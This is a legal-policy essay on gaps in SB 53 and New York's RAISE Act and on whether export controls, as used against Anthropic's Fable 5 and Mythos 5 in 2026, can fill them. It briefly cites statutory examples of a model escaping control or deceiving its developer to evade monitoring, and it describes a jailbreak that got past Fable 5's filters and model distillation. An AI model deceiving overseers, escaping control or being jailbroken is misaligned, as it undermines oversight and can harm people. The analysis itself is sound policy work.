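# Can Export Controls, Compute Checks, Liability, Insurance and National-Security Powers Cover the Gaps in Frontier AI Safety Law?

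## What do speech-resilient AI laws leave uncovered, and what must another instrument do?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Most American law written specifically for these companies comes from the states. California passed the first statute, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois has since enacted a third law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three by the think tank AEI, describes them as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies must document how they manage catastrophic risk, publish much of that documentation, and report serious incidents to the state, but they still decide whether to release a model.

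Part of the reason is the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech and protects companies as well as people. A statute mainly for collecting information is easier to defend in court than one that limits what a model may output or whether a company may release it. Speech-resilient laws are laws drafted with that defence in mind.

Politics did at least as much to shape these laws. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's bill was also stricter at first. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, described a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The amended Act has no such ban. Neither the veto nor the amendment followed a court ruling, so it is still unclear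 whether a ban on release could survive a First Amendment challenge.

### Why AI laws meet the First Amendment

AI regulation can involve several kinds of speech. A model's outputs are words and pictures, a developer's safety documents are statements by a company, and some courts have protected source code as expression. Judges choose which legal test to apply based on what a law does to the speech, and that choice often decides the case.

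A content-based law applies because of what somebody says. Courts subject such laws to strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Laws rarely pass this test, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. A rule against a category of model output is an obvious candidate for strict scrutiny. In 2026, Minnesota adopted such a rule, banning AI tools that make realistic fake nudes of identifiable people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued, arguing that the ban restricts speech by its content, according to the litigation tracker AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The trial judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. On 2 October,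 the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while the suit continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). That order is temporary and does not settle whether the law is valid. Still, it suspended the law after two months in force, and few output rules will have a more sympathetic purpose.

Compelled disclosure raises a different problem, because the First Amendment also protects a speaker's choice to stay silent. Courts choose among three tests here:

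- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what a company must tell the public.
- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from the 1980 case *Central Hudson*, applies to commercial speech, which is roughly speech that proposes a transaction or informs a customer about one. The state needs a substantial interest, a law that directly advances it, and a burden no more extensive than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, from a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, is the most lenient. The state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements that reasonably relate to a substantial interest, so long as the duty is not unduly burdensome.

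Most disclosure laws survive when a court applies *Zauderer*, but judges have become more reluctant to apply it. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down notices that California had required of crisis pregnancy centres, reasoning that abortion was not an uncontroversial subject. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, then applied strict scrutiny to a law requiring social media companies to report on how they moderate hate speech and misinformation, and to another requiring online services to report on the risks they pose to children. The children's case is more worrying for AI safety laws because the court objected that the state was making businesses "opine on and mitigate" a risk. A company that assesses catastrophic risk also forms an opinion about a danger and describes its response.

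A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that blocks speech before it happens, and courts presume it unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War because the government had not overcome that presumption. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-censorship case, sets further conditions for licensing systems. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to make a ban last, and bear the burden of proof. A statute that required a state office to approve each model before release would be subject to these rules if a judge regarded the release as speech.

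### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

The two statutes share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer, and a "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

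SB 53 mainly requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capability, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a working model. The company chooses the thresholds, and it may rewrite the framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

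Frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. Smaller developers' reports cover basic information such as intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every frontier developer must also report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

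New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, after amendments that brought it close to the California law (Davis Polk, 2026). The two laws now differ mostly in how they are administered (New York State Senate, 2026).

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
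| Receiving body | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to add duties by rule | None beyond recognising equivalent federal reporting standards | Yes, including further reporting and publication duties |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
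| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

### Disclosure duties are themselves in dispute

Even modest duties to publish can draw lawsuits. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), a separate law, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data under twelve headings. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law.

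His reasoning was less favorable to the state than the result. PPC Land (2026) reports that he started from a recent Ninth Circuit decision under which a duty to inform the public directly gets strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He found that these summaries probably are commercial speech, since they help people compare AI models. He then applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, because the case was too far removed from misleading advertising. The early record was too thin for him to say whether California had required more than necessary. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of winning.

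The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had published no decision ten days later, and the duty to publish remains in force. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, has sided with California. Its brief, summarised in *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026), argues that courts should apply relaxed review to laws that bring out accurate information about commercial products.

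xAI's theory would not stop at training data. If courts accept it, SB 53 and the RAISE Act come into question as well, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out. The safety laws are in some ways the easier target. A list of data sources is a matter of fact, while a summary of catastrophic risk is partly a judgement, and its readers are the general public as much as customers choosing a product. On the other side, SB 53 lets companies use their own thresholds and their own words. It allows them to redact trade secrets, and it sends summaries of internal risk assessments to a state office in confidence. So "speech-resilient" describes how a law was drafted, and the Ninth Circuit could still prove the drafters wrong.

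### What the disclosure laws leave uncovered

Even if the courts uphold both statutes in full, the largest gap is that neither gives an official the power to stop or delay a release. A California developer satisfies the law if it publishes its report at the same time as the model. The closest thing to a limit on releases is the developer's duty to comply with its own framework. A company that promised to hold back a model above some danger level, and released it anyway, would be in breach. The Attorney General could then sue for at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the smallest revenue that makes a developer "large".

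Like a licence, New York's registration rule bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the Act sets no safety grounds for rejecting a statement. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its owners and its contact persons, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California proposed emergency shutdown authority over AI, baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight. He has in effect conceded that disclosure is not enough, but none of his proposals is law yet.

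The statutes also set no limit on dangerous capability. Both require a company to explain how it decides that a model is too dangerous, but neither sets that level itself or a test that a model must pass. A developer can comply by setting lax thresholds and following them. New York's office can make rules, but the Act directs its extra powers towards more reporting and publication.

Both laws leave published model weights almost entirely uncovered. In an open-weight release, anyone can download, run and modify the model. The release counts as deployment, so the developer owes a transparency report. But the security duty covers only unreleased weights, and downloading public weights is not the "unauthorized access" that the incident rules describe. Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model with a little fine-tuning will probably not be a frontier developer. This is open to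 argument because the definition counts fine-tuning on top of an earlier model, but the main penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

The revenue threshold also matters for original developers. A well-funded start-up can train a model above 10^26 operations while earning very little. It would have to produce the basic transparency report and the incident reports, but the penalty clauses in both states apply only to large frontier developers. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations doesn't trigger even those reporting duties, however capable it is. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. For now, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

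A model that a company uses internally but has not released does not trigger a transparency report, because the report is tied to deployment, which means making a model available to a third party. Large developers must instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer specifies that schedule in California, while in New York the office must agree to it. The state therefore sees the company's summary of its own assessment, and neither Act provides for an inspector who could verify it. California's whistleblower protections help somewhat, since they cover the employees responsible for critical safety risks.

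### How far outside speech doctrine another law can stand

Export rules, damages suits and insurance duties look attractive because they do not seem to be about speech. Whether a court agrees depends on what triggers the rule, and in the case law this is a matter of degree.

At the lightest end of judicial review, courts apply no First Amendment scrutiny. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York authorities used a public-health law to seek the closure of an adult bookshop where customers engaged in prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, because prostitution is not expression and the law did not single out bookshops. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers promised a source anonymity and then named him. The Court let him claim damages because the law on broken promises applies to everyone and its effect on the press was incidental.

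*United States v. O'Brien* (1968) concerned conduct that also expressed a message. A protester burned his draft card after Congress had made it a crime to destroy the cards. The Court upheld his conviction under a test that still governs such cases. The test requires the government to act within its powers and to further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression. The law may burden speech no more than is essential to that interest.

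In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), by contrast, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescribing habits for marketing and barred drug companies from using them to market drugs. Vermont defended the law as commercial regulation, but the Court applied heightened scrutiny because the law disfavoured particular speakers and a particular message. Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had restricted the data for nearly every purpose.

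The same legal instrument can therefore be more or less open to a free-speech challenge, depending on how it is used. A damages claim over poorly secured model weights treats a developer like any other careless company, while a claim over a chatbot's words invites a speech defence. Requiring a licence to ship chips burdens no message, but requiring one to post a file online might. An official who uses a neutral power because of the content of a model's output brings it closer to the content-based restriction in *Sorrell*.

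### Four tests for a substitute

To fill the gaps, an instrument must do more than avoid First Amendment problems. Someone must have the authority to use it, whether the President, an agency, a court or an insurer, and that authority may already exist or need a new statute. The instrument must also work within the limits on that authority, which include the statute's wording, the procedure it requires, the proof a judge will require and free speech protections.

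The third test is whether the instrument reaches a domestic developer. Several of the strongest powers in American law concern foreigners, exports or wartime supply, and they may never cover a company in San Francisco that trains a model in Texas and sells access to customers in Ohio. The fourth test is whether the instrument reaches open weights. No order can recall files that thousands of people have copied, so an instrument must either act before publication or target something other than the files, such as the hardware needed to run them or the finances of the company that released them.

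The answers also depend on the level of government. Export controls and national-security powers are federal, so California or New York cannot use them if the federal government chooses not to act. Tort and insurance law are mainly state law. States can change them, but Congress can override those changes, and SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it. President Trump also issued an executive order in December 2025 that set out possible lawsuits against states over AI laws his administration considers too onerous, according to Davis Polk.

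## Can export controls stop an American company from offering a closed model?

Export control is the only one of the five instruments that has so far taken a frontier model off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, Americans included, and the order stood for 18 days. Both were closed models, meaning that Anthropic kept the weights and customers used the models over the internet.

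Whether Commerce had the power to do this depends on how the law defines an export. Americans lost access as well, more because of how people sign up for online services than because of export law.

### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "items", meaning physical goods, software and technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the June order, quotes the statute's definition of technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of some other item. For example, the drawings for a jet engine are technology, and the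 program that runs the engine is software.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over nearly every item in the United States and every item of American origin elsewhere, according to its rules in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Not all of these items need a licence. That depends on the item's entry in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number, and on the destination, the customer and the use. Items not on the list are labelled EAR99, and companies can usually ship them freely. BIS uses a temporary series of entries, numbered 0Y521, for items it wants to control while it decides where they belong.

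Shipping or transmitting something out of the United States is an export. Because people can also carry know-how abroad, the rules include a "deemed export". Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form in which a program runs, but sending object code abroad is still an export.

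Much then depends on the word "release". A company releases technology or software when it lets a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or when it passes these on in speech or writing. Letting someone stand next to a locked filing cabinet of technical documents is not a release, because they cannot see what is inside.

The rules also don't cover purely domestic dealings. Sending technology or software to someone in the United States who is not a foreign person is not an export. The rules do cover a "transfer (in-country)", which means a change of user or use within a foreign country. They exclude most published information and software, but that exclusion matters far more for open weights than for a closed model.

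Most companies learn of a licence requirement from the control list. BIS can also impose one on a single company's exports of certain items, immediately and without public rulemaking, by sending it what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often as a precursor to a public rule. Anthropic received a letter of this kind in June, though it was far broader.

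### The Fable and Mythos directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released Fable 5 to the public, with filters meant to block dangerous requests, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around the filters. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to the Treasury Secretary. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that ended with the letter.

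The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who represented a customer in a suit against the order. Anthropic needed a licence to send either model abroad, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person in the United States, including one on its own staff, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Lutnick warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". His stated ground was the risk that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models. He mentioned neither cybersecurity nor the jailbreak, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

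None of this was addressed to American users. But Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A billing address or an internet address gives at best a person's location, which can't distinguish a Canadian programmer in San Jose from an American one. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to risk a violation each time a foreigner got through, so it chose to shut off everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access in the middle of an evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

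The government's reasons have to be pieced together from what officials said outside the letter. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office (S&P Global 2026). Another explanation is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and could copy its abilities. That account has a single source,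 and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

Anthropic disputed the facts from the first evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the evidence it had received was verbal and that the jailbreak was narrow, essentially consisting of asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. After two weeks of tests, it reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear technical standards. It argued that nobody could release a new frontier model under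 the standard used against Fable 5.

Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the danger down. Still, officials offered no public technical evidence against its account while the order was in force. In an open letter, over 80 cybersecurity executives also described the danger as exaggerated. The comparison with weaker models matters more under some tests than others. Hoefer distinguishes controlling models that add to what an adversary can already do from controlling any model with a dangerous capability. Anthropic's results nearly settle the matter under the first test but are irrelevant under the second. The argument for the second test is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. Commerce did not explain which test it was applying.

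The order ended in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The permission also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than Fable's filters. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

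By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it reported that this blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. Lutnick's letter also recorded the company's commitments to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

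### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on one section of the regulations and one section of the statute, and neither is a comfortable fit.

The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, dates from 2021 and is meant to keep American items away from foreign military intelligence. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for "specific exports" if it judges that there is too high a risk of the items serving a military-intelligence end use or reaching a military-intelligence end user, directly or by diversion. The end users are the intelligence and reconnaissance arms of armed forces in a list of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The end uses are also narrow, and concern developing, producing, operating or maintaining military equipment for those bodies.

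Lutnick's order applied to every foreign person in the world. The best argument for it relies on the word "diversion". Russian military intelligence could open an account through a front company in a friendly country, so BIS may have to look past the first recipient. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about diversion some factual basis. But the firm found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds, and it is hard to see how "specific exports" can mean all exports, including a Canadian researcher's work at Anthropic's own office. Getting a licence was also unrealistic, because BIS reviews applications under § 744.22 with a presumption of denial.

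The statutory provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of a programme for "emerging and foundational technologies". It mentions interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which seems to describe what Commerce did. But the provision, as reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw, applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires a period of public notice and comment. Commerce can therefore use an interim control after identifying a technology and before writing a full rule for it. It is much less clear that Commerce can use one when it has not identified any technology.

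Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, on what basis it could skip that process. They also asked for the facts behind the military-intelligence finding.

Commerce had a more standard option. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have put models above some technical threshold into the temporary 0Y521 series, so every developer would have known which models were covered. That would avoid singling out one company, but it would not settle what Anthropic exports when a foreigner types a question into Fable 5.

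### Weights, outputs and access

Export controls have the firmest legal footing when they apply to a model's weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, regards the weights as the technology itself, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Sending them to Toronto would be an export, and giving a foreign employee in California access to them would probably be a deemed export. BIS put some weights on the control list in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration then declined to enforce.

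Customers of a closed model never receive its weights, so the public service could continue at home and abroad even if exporting the weights required a licence. That requirement would keep the files in the country and bar some foreign employees from their jobs, possibly including, as Rozenshtein notes, the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

There is some doubt about whether model weights count as technology under the export rules. To qualify, they must be information for developing, producing or using some other controlled item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick named no such item. A court might instead treat weights as software, and would then have to decide whether billions of numbers that nobody can read are more like source code or object code. If they are like object code, showing them to a foreign employee inside the United States would not be an export, though sending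 them abroad would be.

Rozenshtein also considers a theory based on the model's output. If the control list covers equipment and software for cyberattacks, an answer that explains how to build such a tool could itself be "technology." This theory is attractive for the government because nobody can dispute that the user received the answer. It also comes closest to what officials feared.

Lutnick's order instead imposed the requirement on two named models, without describing any dangerous category of output or any controlled item that the outputs would help build, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Most of Fable 5's output is ordinary code, correspondence and the like. To justify cutting off all foreign users because some answers might be controlled technology, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was the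 fact in dispute. Commerce would also have difficulty restricting answers that repeat the details of an already public vulnerability, because the EAR mostly do not cover published information.

An output theory would also bring back the First Amendment problem that makes export control look attractive. A licence requirement that depends on an answer's content looks like a content-based rule, and requiring the licence before the answer exists looks like a prior restraint. The government could reply that it is controlling a tool for attacking computers and that the words are incidental. No court has ruled on that argument for a language model's answers.

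Only the remaining theory, that any remote use by a foreigner is an export, would justify the order as Anthropic understood it, but it also has the most official material against it. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that using software in the cloud is not an export as long as the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the BIS website in June. On this view, the customer buys a service and receives only the software's results, not the software itself.

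BIS took a similar position in 2016, when it wrote the current definitions of "export" and "release" in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. It explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release. Neither is "potential access", since access that nobody has used reveals nothing. The Harvard essay applies this to Fable 5, whose users send prompts and receive answers but never see the weights, architecture or source code. The essay calls treating that exchange as a release "a considerable stretch".

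After Bloomberg published the letter, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, went further, writing that it "is so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API is the connection through which other companies' programs use a model.) The letter covered sending, taking, transferring and releasing "the model", and a chatbot conversation arguably does none of these. If he is right, Anthropic could have complied by keeping the weights in the country and away from its foreign staff. The company probably did not test this reading because it risked criminal penalties and had only 90 minutes to decide.

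Commerce would probably argue that if access to a model lets a determined user reproduce the technology, then giving access amounts to releasing it. A rival can do this through distillation. It puts a very large number of questions to the model and trains its own model on the answers, so that the copy picks up much of the original's ability. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, do this to its models.

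The Harvard essay replies with an analogy to the rules on ordinary software. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the EAR leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. If the chance of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, the chance of distillation should not make a chat a release either. The comparison is not exact, because distillation may be easier and more rewarding than reverse engineering, and sending object code abroad does count as an export. But distillation takes enormous numbers of queries, so the risk of it does not justify an order that covered a foreign student asking one question. That risk would much better support a control aimed at bulk querying from suspicious accounts.

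The regulations' rule on "software keys" may help Commerce more. Since December 2024, a key that gives a user the ability to use a program has needed the same authorisation as the program. That wording could cover the password-like credential that a customer uses to reach a hosted model, and a government lawyer would probably argue that it does. But the rule reads more naturally as dealing with licence keys for software that a customer has or is about to get. It also ties each key to the software's control-list entry, whereas Lutnick did not base his order on a listing.

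Congress has been assuming that BIS lacks this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export jurisdiction to foreign remote access. The bill was still pending in the summer. Mayer Brown reads it as a legislative judgement that BIS needs new authority. Courts tend to give unenacted bills little weight, so this is supporting evidence at most. But taken together with the cloud opinions and the wording on release, it suggests that Commerce has the weaker argument, at least for a rule covering every foreign user.

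### Legion's lawsuit and the limits on court review

Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued over the order, though Anthropic itself did not. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, filed in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, Legion described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

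Legion argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", as Rasser quotes it. Those sources included ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a sanctions law whose Berman Amendment stops the President from restricting trade in "informational materials". Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser says the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs. That made it a promising argument in a case about switching off a product used around the world.

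No court decided any of this. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic had restored access. The order was no longer hurting anyone by then, so a judge had little left to fix. Without a ruling, Commerce could send the same letter again on the same theory.

If Legion had pressed on, ECRA would have stood in its way. In most disputes with a federal agency, the challenger uses the Administrative Procedure Act, which obliges agencies to take public comment on new rules and lets courts set aside arbitrary or unlawful decisions. ECRA exempts export controls from both provisions. The relevant section, U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), provides that functions under the export-control subchapter "shall not be subject to" the provisions on rulemaking and judicial review, apart from two cross-referenced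 exceptions. A company therefore cannot use the Act to argue that BIS ignored the evidence, treated it worse than its competitors or failed to explain its decision, which would have been some of the most natural complaints about the June order.

A company can still go to court on some grounds. Judges are very reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so a First Amendment challenge would probably be heard. A plaintiff can also argue that an official acted wholly outside the powers Congress granted, as Legion did in its complaint. The Supreme Court allowed such a suit in *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), where a labour board had disobeyed a plain statutory command, but it has kept the exception narrow. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), it compared a claim of this type to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Such a claim usually fails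 unless the agency's misreading of the law was blatant.

If a court decided the access question afresh, Commerce would probably lose because of the cloud opinions and the definition of release. Under the narrower form of review, Commerce may need only a reading that is not plainly ruled out, and the distillation argument or the software-key rule might supply one. The major questions doctrine weighs against Commerce, because it requires the government to show clear authority. How that doctrine and the narrower review would fit together in an export case is unsettled.

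A company can also defy the letter and defend itself when BIS seeks a penalty, since one of ECRA's exceptions concerns civil penalties. But it would risk criminal prosecution to get that hearing, and few boards would agree to that. The government also had few internal checks to slow the decision. Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need the State, Defense and Energy sign-off involved in reviewing a licence application. Spencer Fane notes that the 30 June withdrawal came with no criteria for bringing the controls back and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

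### If developers could check nationality

However a court ruled on remote access, export controls would still concern foreigners. An American citizen using Fable 5 in Ohio is not a foreign person, and the model's answer does not leave the country, so this use is not an export under any theory of weights, outputs or remote access. Lutnick's letter cut off American users only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users.

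That may not last. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to prepare for compliance. Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, tells developers and their customers to consider whether they need similar controls in its client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Banks and employers already check identity documents, so the task is not technically unusual, but checking hundreds of millions of users would be expensive and intrusive.

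If the checks worked, a second letter like the first would cut off customers abroad and foreign nationals in the United States. The developer would lose foreign revenue and the help of foreign researchers, which would seriously hurt a frontier company. American businesses with staff overseas would also be affected, as Legion was, and would have to check their own employees. But the developer could keep selling the model to Americans and permanent residents, however dangerous it was.

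This would be an odd result for a safety measure. The letter would cut off a hospital in Toronto but leave the model available to an American criminal who wanted help with a cyberattack. It also would not address a model that escapes its developer's control while American staff are testing it. Export law distinguishes people by nationality because its purpose is to deny advantages to foreign powers, whereas SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, regardless of who causes them.

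The government would still have some influence over domestic releases, because it could use the threat of a letter in bargaining. Anthropic's new classifier screens Americans' requests as well as foreigners', and the company promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Two weeks after the June letter, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that the industry was now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread.

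The strength of that threat depends on how much business a company would lose if it received a letter. In June, a letter meant losing the whole market. A developer that can verify its customers' nationality would lose only the foreign part, so every frontier developer now has a reason to build those checks.

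## Can export law stop the publication of model weights?

Export law is far more lenient with published weights than with a chatbot, because the EAR generally stop applying to weights once they are public. Yet a developer that publishes its weights cannot check users' nationalities or shut off their access. Anyone can download the files, including the foreign military-intelligence agencies that Lutnick's June letter was supposed to keep out.

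### The published exclusion

The relevant rule, 15 C.F.R. § 734.7 (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), excludes unclassified technology and software from the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes making it available through open subscriptions, public libraries, open conferences or a public website. The exclusion also covers papers, datasets and algorithms sent to co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers with the intention that they will become public if accepted.

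Developers often attach a licence to the weights they release. In its client note *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects many open-weight models to qualify for the exclusion, depending on their licences. The exclusion's wording concerns passing the file on, so a licence that lets everyone copy the weights but forbids using them to build weapons probably still qualifies. A licence that forbids sharing the files probably doesn't, and neither does a release to approved applicants only. This penalises caution, because a company that vets each recipient still holds a controlled item and has to think about who is foreign, while a company that gives the same file to everyone does not.

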